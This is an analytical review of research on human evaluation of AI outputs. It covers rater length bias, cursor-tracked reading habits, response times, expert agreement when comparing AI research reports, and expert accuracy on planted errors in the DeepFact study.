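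P = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

For summaries of the same article, rated by workers who had read it, r was 0.55 and P was about 68%. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues also preferred the longer answer 68% of the time, although the texts they judged were much longer in some fields, with human answers to the history questions averaging 356 words. The comparison is crude because the raters, tasks and length gaps were all different, but it doesn't suggest that people rely more on length when there is more to read.

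In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models over three rounds of increasingly complex tasks. They concluded that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. However, density is not the same as length, and the rating form also changed between rounds, from detailed scales to checklists. Tired or less closely guided evaluators might have behaved the same way with short texts.

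Researchers could test the claim directly by pairing texts with the same content, one with 30% more words than the other, and measuring how often raters choose the longer one when the shorter has 100, 1,000 or 5,000 words. None of these studies did this, and none used texts as long as a research report.

These studies also don't show agreement rising on a shared cue while accuracy falls, as it did in the shared-cue calculation. The study by Liu and colleagues comes closest on agreement. Workers agreed more without the article (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35) than with it (0.22), as we would expect if they shared a taste in summaries but read the articles differently. But the summaries were the same length in both conditions, and there was no independently correct score for comparing the accuracy of the ratings.

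Agreement among the experts was highest in history (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, against 0.40 to 0.52 in the three other fields with more than one expert). The history pairs had the longest human answers and the largest difference in length between human and model answers, so the experts could have agreed because they judged by length. But when both answers were human, the history experts chose the one more popular on Reddit 80% of the time, the highest rate of any field. Popularity is a rough guide to quality, and the figure is based on only five pairs, but there is no sign here that accuracy fell.

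There is evidence on how a confident tone affects raters' accuracy, but not on how it affects their agreement. Hosking and colleagues report good agreement on factual errors in their earlier experiment (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is more reliable than kappa when labels are rare), but they do not break agreement down by tone. Their published data could be used to check whether workers agreed more about the assertive responses, where the workers appear to have missed the most errors.

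## How much of a response raters read

Raters who miss an error may have read it and believed it, or they may never have reached it. Most studies can't distinguish these cases because they record raters' decisions but not what the raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded both. In its dataset, PreferRead, raters often skipped the end of a response, and raters who agreed with each other had read no more of the text than raters who disagreed.

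### Following the cursor

The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. They recruited 300 people online, and each chose the more helpful response in ten pairs, so three people judged every pair. Everyone earned $3 however long they took, which gave them a reason to hurry.

*Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) introduced a method that blurs all the text except a small area around the cursor, so people have to move the cursor along each line to read it. The word-by-word reading times it recorded correlated well with eye-tracking data for the same texts.

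The software logged when the cursor entered and left each character, and De Langis and colleagues added up the times for each word. They then discarded any stop shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably just passing over the word, or longer than four seconds, when the rater was probably distracted. Word coverage is the share of words with any reading time left. The researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials with word coverage below 10%.

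To describe reading order, the researchers divided each item into the prompt, the response the rater chose and the response the rater rejected. They counted a visit to a part as reading only if it lasted at least a second. Path length is the number of moves between parts, so a rater who reads the prompt and then each response once has a path length of 2. Returning to a part counts as re-reading, and going back and forth between the two responses is a loop.

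Raters re-read something in 54% of trials and looped in 18%. They returned to the response they chose in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected response in 25%. Reading all three parts takes two moves and each return adds at least one, so the average path length should be at least 2.9, but it was 2.47. Either raters fairly often spent less than a second on a whole part, or the measures differ in what counts as a visit.

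### What a coverage of 55% means

On average, raters covered 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the responses. Readers take in many short or predictable words without stopping on them, so these figures don't mean that raters left almost half of each response unread. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people comparing responses that averaged 58 words. Even in texts that short, the readers' eyes did not settle on 51% of the words. People also skip more when they read for a purpose. In *ZuCo 2.0* (2019), participants passed over more words when looking for a particular relation in a sentence than when reading normally.

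The 160-millisecond cutoff lowers coverage further. A rater who read every word while moving the cursor at a steady 240 words a minute would spend about 250 milliseconds on an average word but only about 130 on a three-letter word, which would count as unread. Words of up to three letters make up roughly 40% of ordinary English, so this rater's coverage would be near 0.6. (The actual raters moved somewhat more slowly, which would put three-letter words close to the cutoff.) Coverage is therefore more useful for comparing raters or passages than for estimating how much text went unread.

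### Skipped endings

Raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more toward the end, especially in the response they rejected. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response (about 17% of the average length) and 15.6 words of the chosen one (about 11%). These shares are much smaller than the 45% of words left out of coverage, so "skipped" must have a stricter definition, perhaps that the cursor never touched the word.

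De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognize the worse response early and stop reading it. This would save effort and usually do no harm, but a response whose best material comes last might lose because the rater never got to it. The data can't separate these explanations because no raters were assigned to read to the end. A rater who stops early can still see how long the response is, so unread text may count in the response's favor through length bias.

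Similarly, in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found that the further people read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. They had 59 crowd workers put questions to AI models and judge the answers, while webcams estimated where the workers were looking.

Workers in this study reached the end of short responses quickly and then looked back over them, but in longer responses their attention stayed mostly on the early part. In some sessions they barely read the response at all, even though quality checks had already removed 24 of the original 83 workers. The difference between short and long responses is some evidence that raters read the later parts of longer texts less closely, but the layout may have exaggerated it. The rating questions appeared just below the response, and the webcam was imprecise, so a look at the questions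 could have been recorded as attention to the last lines of a short text.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, which seems to conflict with the earlier evidence. However, the "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, not from the readers' own choices. A rater can also spend longer on the strange parts of a bad response and still skip its ending.

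PreferRead measures position as a share of the response rather than in words, so it doesn't show whether raters stop after a certain share or a certain number of words. In a 9,000-word report, raters who lose interest in the last 15% would miss about 1,350 words, while raters who lose interest after about 300 words would miss nearly all of it. The gradual rise in skipping could also come from individual raters stopping abruptly at different points.

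### Agreement among raters who skip

Krippendorff's alpha in PreferRead was 0.25, which is low but not unusual for subjective tasks. If raters chose the two responses about equally often, any given pair of raters agreed on 62.5% of items on average, and all three agreed on about 44%.

To see whether reading habits went with agreement, the researchers compared pairs of raters who made the same choice with pairs who did not.

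| Average for each group | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Path length | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Time per word in the responses | 315 ms | 338 ms |

Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while looping (going back and forth between responses) was more common among raters who disagreed. Close calls probably explain the looping, since two raters who can't decide often end up choosing differently. Re-reading is more often a final check on a choice the rater has already made, since 74% of those who re-read anything finished on the response they chose. Making raters re-read would therefore not necessarily improve agreement. The differences are also less certain than the published p-values suggest, because the tests treat each pair of raters as independent even though every rater belongs to about 20 pairs.

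Raters who disagreed spent more time per word, a difference of about six seconds for two responses of average length. Because the measure is per word, it does not show that people disagree more about longer texts.

The near-equal coverage matters most for anyone who monitors quality by agreement, because they could not have used agreement to identify the raters who skipped text. If the last sentence of a response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and all three raters stop before reaching it, they may still agree on which response is better, and nobody could tell from alpha that they had missed the error. In the earlier calculation with hypothetical raters, agreement also held steady when both raters stopped after 50 claims, while their accuracy fell.

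This last step is an inference. The raters in PreferRead gave preferences, and the researchers planted no errors. Without known answers, the study can't show that anyone missed an error by skipping text. Average coverage is also imprecise, since two raters with the same coverage may have skipped different passages. A better test would check whether raters who reached the last lines agreed more than those who did not, and the published data should allow it.

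The texts were also short. De Langis and colleagues excluded the longest tenth of items to reduce the raters' workload. In the remaining items, the prompt and both responses together had at most 825 words, and the longest single response had 338. Research reports are often more than ten times as long, and PreferRead provides little evidence about how people would read them. Reading with a cursor is also slower than normal reading, which may have encouraged skipping, although some pilot participants said the cursor helped them concentrate.

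### Errors that raters read and accept

Raters who read a response to the end can still miss an error there. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with AI answers of 42 to 150 words, and asked whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted an error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. Using a statistical model, they estimated that participants rejected these wrong answers 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

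Participants who missed these errors seem to have read the wrong conclusions and accepted them, perhaps because the reasoning was sound. They are very unlikely to have skipped the conclusions, since the longest answer takes less than 40 seconds to read and the conclusion was set apart under its own label.

Friedman and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that medium-length answers may be best for spotting errors. Their seven wrong answers were spread across three length groups, with only two or three per group, so one easy problem could account for the peak at medium length.

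### Whether time keeps up with length

If raters read long texts as closely as short ones, the time they take should rise in step with length. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) examined this in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of AI responses. The median correlation across raters between each rater's response time and text length was 0.47.

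Raters spend more time on longer texts, but not necessarily in proportion to length. A correlation measures how consistently time rises with length, not how steeply. Suppose one rater spends 0.25 seconds per word, and another spends a minute on each pair plus 0.05 seconds per word. The correlation between time and length is 1 for both raters. But when the text grows from 400 to 800 words, the first rater's time doubles from 100 to 200 seconds, while the second's rises only from 80 to 100.

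It would be more informative to estimate

time = a + b·words

Here a is the time a rater spends regardless of length, and b is the extra time per word. If raters skim longer texts, b should be lower for those texts. When a is large, careful reading can look like skimming in a comparison of total times alone. For example, if a is 60 seconds and b is 0.25 seconds, a rater who reads every word takes 110 seconds for 200 words and 160 for 400, an increase of only 45%. In MultiPref, a is probably large, because the recorded times include justifying the choice and answering extra questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

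Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that raters may skim or skip parts of longer texts. They hoped to use fast responses as a sign of strong preferences, and expected this to work better if they compared response times only among texts of similar length. Restricting the comparison made little difference, which led them to question whether longer texts need more time. Their suspicion is reasonable, but this result doesn't establish it, because response time was a poor guide to preference strength in this dataset however they grouped the texts.

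They also found that consensus among the four raters hardly changed with length (median correlation −0.07). Their consensus score counts a slight preference as half a clear one, so even this small decline may reflect weaker preferences rather than more disagreement. They excluded pairs in which either text was longer than 1,024 tokens (about 770 words), so a sharp change beyond that length would not appear in their data.

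On some tasks, time keeps pace with length over a much wider range. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023) timed people as they extracted specified information from judges' sentencing remarks. Their time rose roughly linearly with word count. With software, they took 102 seconds per document, about a tenth of the manual time for documents of 4,000 words or more. This implies that manual extraction took around 17 minutes for 4,000 words, which is close to an ordinary reading speed. But this task requires people to look for particular facts throughout a document, whereas someone choosing between two responses can stop reading at any point.

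Raters may also spend less time per word on a longer text because they have become familiar with it, rather than because they are careless. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters took longer over segments with more words, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 across three rating methods. They took less time over a segment when it belonged to a longer document (−0.14 to −0.17), probably because they already knew the context. The clause raters in Krishna and colleagues' study also sped up once they knew the story. A fall in b could therefore come from skimming or from familiarity, and researchers would need to plant known errors late in a text to tell which.

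## Experts comparing research reports

The reading studies only cover texts of up to a few hundred words. Research reports are much longer, and the people who compare them are usually paid experts. In published studies, these experts agree between 55% and 84% of the time. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how researchers handled ties and which systems they compared.

### Three reports at a time

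In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) collected expert rankings for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions for systems that write cited reports. The benchmark's model grader averages four scores: how many expected points a report covers (answer recall), how many of its paragraphs stay on topic (answer relevance), how many of its claims are fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and how many of its citations support the claims they are attached to (citation precision).

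The experts were four computer scientists and a mathematician. For each of 200 questions, two of them read the same three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives three pairwise judgments, so there were 600 pairs, each judged by two experts. The 400 rankings took 45 to 50 minutes each, or more than 300 hours in total, at about $31 an hour.

That allows about 16 minutes per report, enough to read 3,800 words at 240 words a minute, with no time left to check sources. OpenAI's research system was one of the six compared, and its reports in *DRBench Pro* averaged about 5,300 words. If its reports here were about as long, the experts must have read them quickly or skimmed.

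The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, with cases where only one expert declared a tie counted as disagreements. According to the paper, agreement rises to 82.9% if those cases earn half credit. That figure cannot be right, because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, and half credit for every disagreement would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%.

The 82.9% agreement makes sense if pairs on which exactly one expert declared a tie earned full credit. Those would then be 27.9% of all pairs, and the two experts would have named opposite winners on 17.1%. Half credit for the one-tie pairs would lower agreement to about 69%.

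This breakdown makes it possible to estimate what the experts would have done without the option of a tie. Suppose an expert who declared a tie would otherwise have tossed a coin, and let b be the share of pairs on which both declared a tie. Then

forced-choice agreement = (0.55 − b) + (0.279 + b)/2 ≈ 0.69 − b/2

If the two experts' ties were unrelated, b would be about 3%. If they tended to declare ties on the same pairs, it might be 10%. Forced-choice agreement would then be between 64% and 68%, or slightly higher if experts who call a tie still lean toward the better report. So the experts behind the 55% figure often couldn't separate two reports, but when both named a winner, they named the same one about three times in four.

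### How similar the systems were

Experts should agree more easily when one report is clearly better. To test this, the researchers recalculated agreement for subsets of their six systems.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Grader's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| High, middle and low | 64.1% | 71.4% |
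| High and low | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that agreement falls when systems are close in quality. Agreement was higher for systems that were far apart, but it was no lower for the best two or three than for all six, perhaps because most of the six were already fairly close. The samples are also small. Six systems make 15 pairings, so each pairing would have about 40 pairs of reports if the systems appeared equally often. The 73.1% would then have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

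Even so, the effect is plausible, and it could easily be mistaken for an effect of length. If a study of short answers included some very weak systems and a study of reports compared only the leading ones, raters would agree less on the reports even if length made no difference.

Presentation may matter too. The experts ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, fifth of the six systems, while the grader ranked it second. The researchers had put every report into the same format to hide which system wrote it, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse. Elicit's wording may also have hurt its ranking, since other researchers who later checked single claims often found Elicit's confusing. Leaving Elicit out raised the grader's agreement with the experts from 51.6% to 58.9%, but agreement between experts rose only from 55.0% to 57.0%.

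Noisy judgments of single pairs can still produce a reliable ranking of systems. If each judgment independently had a 60% chance of favoring the better system, a majority of 80 judgments would favor it about 96% of the time. The paper accordingly recommends using overall preferences to rank systems and advises against using them to assess single reports. But averaging would not remove a bias that all the experts shared, such as a dislike of a particular format.

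### Different priorities or inconsistent ratings

The researchers also had the experts rate reports on separate criteria before ranking them, which took 90 minutes for three reports. One expert's rankings most closely followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation support and relevance. Background, organization and flow mattered more to some experts than to others. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to these different ideas of what makes a good report.

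That is a reasonable explanation, but the data can't rule out simple inconsistency. Each expert rated at most ten sets of reports in this part of the study, and different experts rated different questions. An expert who seems to care most about citations may just have been given questions where the citations varied most.

The missing test is to have the same experts rank the same reports again a few weeks later. If they nearly always repeated their own rankings, their disagreements with each other would reflect different priorities. If they changed their rankings as often as they disagreed with colleagues, the disagreements would reflect inconsistency. The distinction matters for length because fatigue and skimming should make experts less consistent on longer reports, while their priorities could stay the same.

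### Deeper expertise

In one condition, four of the five experts chose questions in or near their own fields. In the other, all five wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. The table shows how often the model grader agreed with them about pairs of reports. The first row compares the grader's average score with the expert's overall preference, and the other rows compare the grader's and expert's judgments on the same criterion.

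| Judgment | Near their field (60 pairs) | Their own questions (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The researchers conclude that the grader's judgments are closer to a general researcher's than to a specialist's. The evidence for this is weak, though a specialist may well notice things that both a model and a general researcher miss. With samples this small, a gap of 7.7 points in overall preference would occur by chance about one time in three. In the second condition, the researchers also replaced Elicit with another system and added the mathematician. Only one expert rated each set, so the comparison can't show whether specialists agree more with each other.

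In a follow-up, experts revisited 151 passages on which they and the grader had disagreed about relevance. They saw the grader's reasoning, where there was any, and could keep their judgment, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their judgment only 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. Experts working near their field were more likely to switch, and those who had written the question were more likely to call the difference subjective.

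The passages were probably hard cases, since they came from the reports with the most disagreement. Even so, experts firmly defended surprisingly few of their disputed judgments, only about one in six. When they didn't, some may have been correcting a mistake, while others may have deferred to an explanation that sounded good, which a specialist seems less likely to do.

### Agreement on other report benchmarks

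The largest set of human judgments on research reports comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree. Three of these raters judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports and had to choose a winner. Agreement was 71.4%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, and all three raters chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

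Several parts of the procedure probably raised agreement. Raters first had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of practice pairs. The researchers gave them written instructions on which criterion took priority when criteria conflicted, with a warning that longer reports are not automatically better. The researchers also reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4. But they kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices harder.

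The instructions also told raters to read both reports in full and then reread them side by side, in an average of 10 to 15 minutes. At 240 words a minute, a rater can read 3,600 words in 15 minutes, which is enough to read two 900-word reports twice, so either these reports were short by current standards or the raters skimmed.

In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare each pair of reports that combined text and images. Agreement was 69.8%, but the surviving records don't show how the researchers counted ties. In a small later test, two raters could choose either report or a tie. They agreed on 13 of 20 pairs (65%), with a kappa of 0.466. This kappa was higher than the larger dataset's, despite the lower percentage, because raters are less likely to agree by chance with three options than with two.

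Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement figures from other benchmarks, including 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. Their summary doesn't give the number of options raters had in each. The next table shows how much that number matters. Its kappas, except for the two published ones, are calculated as if raters used all their options equally, which makes chance agreement one half with two options and one third with three.

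| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa with two options | Kappa with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | – | 0.33 |
| Huang and colleagues, small test | 65% | – | 0.47 (published) |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Huang and colleagues, main study | 69.8% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 0.43 (published) | – |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

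After correcting for chance, the 68.4% agreement for DeepResearch Bench is barely better than the 55.0% for ScholarQA-CS2 if its raters had two options, but substantially better if they had three. The ScholarQA-CS2 kappa may be slightly too high, because the experts probably declared ties less often than they named either report the winner. If the two experts' ties were unrelated, the earlier breakdown implies that 17% of judgments were ties, which would make kappa 0.28.

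ResearchQA stands out on either assumption, and DeepResearchGym, another benchmark in the same summary, has a kappa of 0.87. The number of systems can't explain all the variation. ResearchQA compared only three, which might have made the choices easier, but DeepResearchGym compared seven. How much the systems differed, how long the reports were and how the researchers chose the pairs could all contribute.

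### Whether agreement limits accuracy

Lv and colleagues describe their 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model that learns from these preferences. Their best grader matched the majority vote on 65.7% of test pairs, so if they are right, it had little room to improve. But whether the limit holds depends on why the raters disagreed.

Suppose 43% of pairs have an obvious winner and raters choose at random on the other 57%. Two raters will then agree on about 71.4% of pairs, and no grader can expect to match the majority more often than that. Suppose instead that every pair has a better report, and that each rater independently identifies it 82.7% of the time. Two raters will again agree on about 71.4% of pairs, but a perfect grader would match the majority of three raters 92% of the time.

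Three votes per pair are not enough to distinguish these two situations, because both produce the same share of unanimous results. Five votes per pair would be enough, because three-to-two splits would occur on 36% of pairs in the first situation and 20% in the second.

Graders sometimes agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The grader built by Huang and colleagues agreed with the majority preference on 73.5% of pairs, while agreement between annotators was 69.8%. On the best and worst systems in ScholarQA-CS2, the grader matched the experts 83.7% of the time and the experts matched each other 73.1% of the time. If the grader always preferred the stronger system and each expert independently did so 83.7% of the time, two experts would agree on 72.7% of pairs, which is close to the observed 73.1%.

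So moderate agreement is compatible with fairly accurate experts, though these studies have no known answers that could confirm their accuracy.

### One item at a time

Agreement is much higher when people check a report for specific content. In *DRBench Pro*, pairs of annotators labeled 3,695 items across 12 reports, with a kappa of 0.841 before a third person settled their disagreements. They marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, based on whether the report explained a particular relationship that Wikipedia describes. One item, for a report on early dungeon-exploration games, concerns players who copied their saved games to get around permanent death.

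As in clause-by-clause rating of summaries, annotators don't have to weigh one point against another, and here they also know from each item what to look for. Two people could label all of a report's roughly 308 items identically and still miss an invented statistic on a subject the items don't cover, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. The high kappa shows that people can reliably find specified content in a report, but it doesn't measure how well they can judge whether the report is right.

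A narrow question isn't enough by itself. The ScholarQA-CS2 criteria are also narrower than an overall preference, yet the grader agreed with experts on only 43% to 63% of pairs when both judged the same criterion. One question asked experts whether a report covered everything they expected, and people expect different things. An item that states the expected fact removes that source of disagreement. (These figures compare a model with people, so they are only a rough guide to how well two people would agree.)

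Raters may also disagree because they check different parts of a report. For the citation criteria, experts picked five to eight central claims, which often differed from those the grader checked. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the grader had also judged. When the question was whether a claim had full support, their verdicts matched the grader's in 69% of cases. For whether a given citation backed its claim, the figure was 75%. When they disagreed about full support, the grader was usually more lenient.

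Longer reports should make this worse. If two people each check six random claims in a report with 20 claims, the chance that they have no claims in common is 8%. With 100 claims, it is 68%. People tend to choose important claims, so the real overlap would be higher. But two careful raters could still reach different verdicts on a long report because they checked different claims.

In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) try to keep the harder questions while directing raters to the same passages. Three experts compare each pair of reports on eight aspects of reasoning, such as whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the conclusions are suitably qualified. For each pair, a language model writes questions, points to passages and gives examples of good and bad reasoning. This guidance should help the experts agree, but if the model misses a flaw, all three are more likely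 to miss it too.

Narrow items can still capture much of what experts value in a whole report. In *DRBench Pro*, three experts scored 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. A coverage score built from a model grader's item labels had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' mean overall rating. However, the experts also scored breadth and depth, which may have encouraged them to think of quality as coverage.

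The correlation of 0.83 also implies that individual experts' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.43 or more, by the usual formula for an average of three ratings. That minimum is rough because there were only 12 questions, with six reports each.

The close match between the experts' ratings and the coverage scores is also some evidence against a strong length bias. Across the whole benchmark, the six systems behind these reports had average lengths from 1,523 to 8,987 words, but their average coverage scores were all between 44.8% and 47.8%. Experts who simply preferred the longest reports would not have matched the coverage scores so closely. If length and coverage were unrelated among these reports, the experts' ratings could have correlated with length at no more than about 0.55, so a moderate bias is still possible.

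### Reports and shorter answers

After allowing for ties and chance, agreement on most of these report comparisons corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.55, and agreement in ResearchQA and DeepResearchGym is well above that. Crowd workers in the cursor-tracking study had an alpha of 0.25 when choosing between chat answers of at most 338 words. By this comparison, agreement is no lower for reports than for chat answers, but the people judging reports had more expertise, and some were also trained and screened.

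It is fairer to compare the experts who judged reports with the specialists whom Xu and colleagues hired to judge answers of up to a few hundred words. Those specialists had kappas of 0.40 to 0.65, somewhat higher than the 0.28 to 0.43 in the two largest studies of reports. But many of them were choosing between a human answer and one from GPT-3, which may have been easier than choosing between two modern research systems. The ScholarQA-CS2 subsets suggest that a difference in the systems alone could produce a gap this large.

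There is therefore no good evidence that experts agree less about research reports than about short answers, but the studies differ so much that a modest decline would be easy to miss. In a direct test, the same systems would produce both a 300-word answer and a full report on each question, and the same experts would rank each set.

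## Experts tested on planted errors in research reports

The studies of paired reports measured how often experts agree, but without known answers they could not test accuracy. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues hid 143 known-answer items among 621 claims from research reports and had specialists check the claims without help. The specialists labeled 60.8% of the known-answer items correctly.

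The method resembles the use of hidden expert-scored essays in large testing programs. One advantage over those essays is that a deliberately falsified sentence is false whatever other raters think of it. The study measured accuracy but not agreement, since each expert checked different reports.

### The experts and their task

The experts were PhD students who had published and reviewed papers in their fields, which ranged from control theory to public health. Each wrote six research questions on narrow topics they knew well. Three AI research systems answered the questions, and each expert picked the three reports, one per system, that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports in five fields, which implies that there were only five experts.

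In a pilot, the researchers found that one report could contain hundreds of checkable statements and that a hard one could take hours to check. So they sampled about 41 sentences per report, favoring those central to its argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The researchers already knew whether nine or ten of these were correct.

Experts marked each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. One wrong detail made the whole sentence contradictory. For example, one sentence correctly described how some researchers had tested a system, but it counted as contradictory because it also implied that a well-known set of simple questions required several steps of reasoning.

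The project spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, 323 of which the researchers' own team checked. That is about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of checking, or roughly 17 for the first label. Experts were paid only if they passed a hidden accuracy check. Haste is therefore less likely to explain their mistakes than those of the crowd workers who had three minutes per pair of responses.

### True and false items

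The researchers made 120 false items by altering sentences in the reports. They introduced three kinds of error:

- **Sourcing.** A report credited a 2025 paper with a finding about how antibiotic resistance spreads, and a 2012 paper with a finding about resistance genes that occur naturally in soil bacteria. The altered sentence swapped the two papers.
- **Analysis.** A report put the frequency of resistance genes in soil at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered sentence made it one per 300.
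- **Generalization.** A report described perseverance as one of several factors associated with language learners' listening scores, along with motivation and age. The altered sentence called it the primary factor and gave the other two little influence.

The other 23 items were not altered in this way and were presumably true. True items are harder to confirm because every part of the sentence needs support and no equally credible source can contradict it. For example, the benchmark labels as supported the claim that exact-match scoring is common for short answers but works less well for long ones. Several independent papers back both parts.

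About a month after the last round, the researchers showed the experts all the known-answer items and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with all but one of the labels (99.3%). That is reassuring, although people who know how an item was made may be inclined to accept its label.

### What 60.8% accuracy means

An accuracy of 60.8% is hard to interpret because 120 of the 143 items were false. Someone who marked every claim "not supported" without reading it would have scored 84%, while someone who trusted every claim would have scored 16%.

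Huang and colleagues don't report the experts' accuracy separately for true and false items. But the experts labeled 87 items correctly in total, which limits how many of the 120 planted errors they could have caught. If they got all 23 true items right, they caught 64 errors (53%). If they got every true item wrong, they caught 87 (73%). The most plausible figure seems to be about 55%, which assumes they accepted 90% of the true items. The experts still reported high confidence in their labels.

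The same experts would label much more than 60.8% of claims correctly if the mix of supported and unsupported claims were closer to that of ordinary reports. Of the test claims that the researchers had not falsified, 27% ended up labeled as unsupported. An expert who catches 55% of errors and accepts 90% of true claims would label about 81% of those unfalsified claims correctly.

These estimates assume that the 23 unaltered items were all true and that the researchers scored the experts' answers using two labels. When they scored automatic checkers, they merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported", and they presumably did the same for the experts. If they instead required an exact match among three labels, some experts who noticed an error would have lost credit for calling it inconclusive, and the real detection rate would be higher.

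The figure is also imprecise. If the 143 items were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. It should be wider here because there were only five people, and one unusually careful or careless person could shift the result considerably.

### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be harder to spot than natural ones. The researchers designed them to look credible, and an expert can't detect swapped sources without knowing or opening at least one of the papers. But some natural errors are just as hard to spot. One report claimed that in a 2024 trial, 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the press release the report cited did not mention it.

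Planted errors could also be easier to catch, because an altered sentence may clash with the rest of the report. In two of the three published examples, the altered sentence lacks the original's web link. If the links were missing in the test too, an attentive expert might have become suspicious.

Natural errors involve matters of judgment more often than planted ones do. One report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty, and the expert marked this inconclusive because recent reviews did not establish it. Two specialists could reasonably disagree about that claim, but not about the figure of one gene per 300 cells, which is wrong.

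Planting errors in existing sentences also doesn't test whether experts notice missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. All seven that they missed involved information Litvak had deleted. People may not share this weakness, but a test that asks about one sentence at a time can hardly reveal whether a report leaves out an important study. Litvak adds that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

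The experts in *DeepFact* also knew which sentences to check, unlike the raters in an older experiment on peer review. A medical journal sent those raters three reports of clinical trials, each altered to contain nine major errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0 for the three papers, or around 30% of the errors.

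The errors and reviewers differed too much for a direct comparison, and reviewers may not mention every flaw they notice. But someone reading a whole research report has to find the errors, as the reviewers did, so the 55% detection rate on preselected sentences is probably higher than it would be in ordinary reading.

### Judging disputes

The researchers then gave the experts a different job, which was to decide between an existing label and a model's objection to it. The procedure had five steps:

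1. An expert labels each claim without help and explains the label.
2. A model checks the same claims. If it reaches the same verdict as the existing label, the label stands.
3. If the model disagrees, it submits its own verdict with evidence and an explanation.
4. The expert compares the two cases and accepts or rejects the challenge. Experts know that both sides make mistakes, but not how good the model is.
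5. Accepted challenges change the labels, and a stronger model challenges the revised set.

The experts went through one unaided round and three rounds of disputes. The first dispute round used SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The next two used versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer items |
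|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| SmolAgents | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

(Another passage in the paper implies 86.0% for the third row, a difference of one item.)

By the end, the experts had 130 of the 143 items right, so they caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%. Judging a dispute took about 55% as long as labeling a claim from scratch in the first round of disputes, and about 30% as long in the later two.

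Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, written by members of the team, attributes the gain to the difference between the two tasks. An expert starting from nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an expert judging a dispute can concentrate on comparing two specific arguments.

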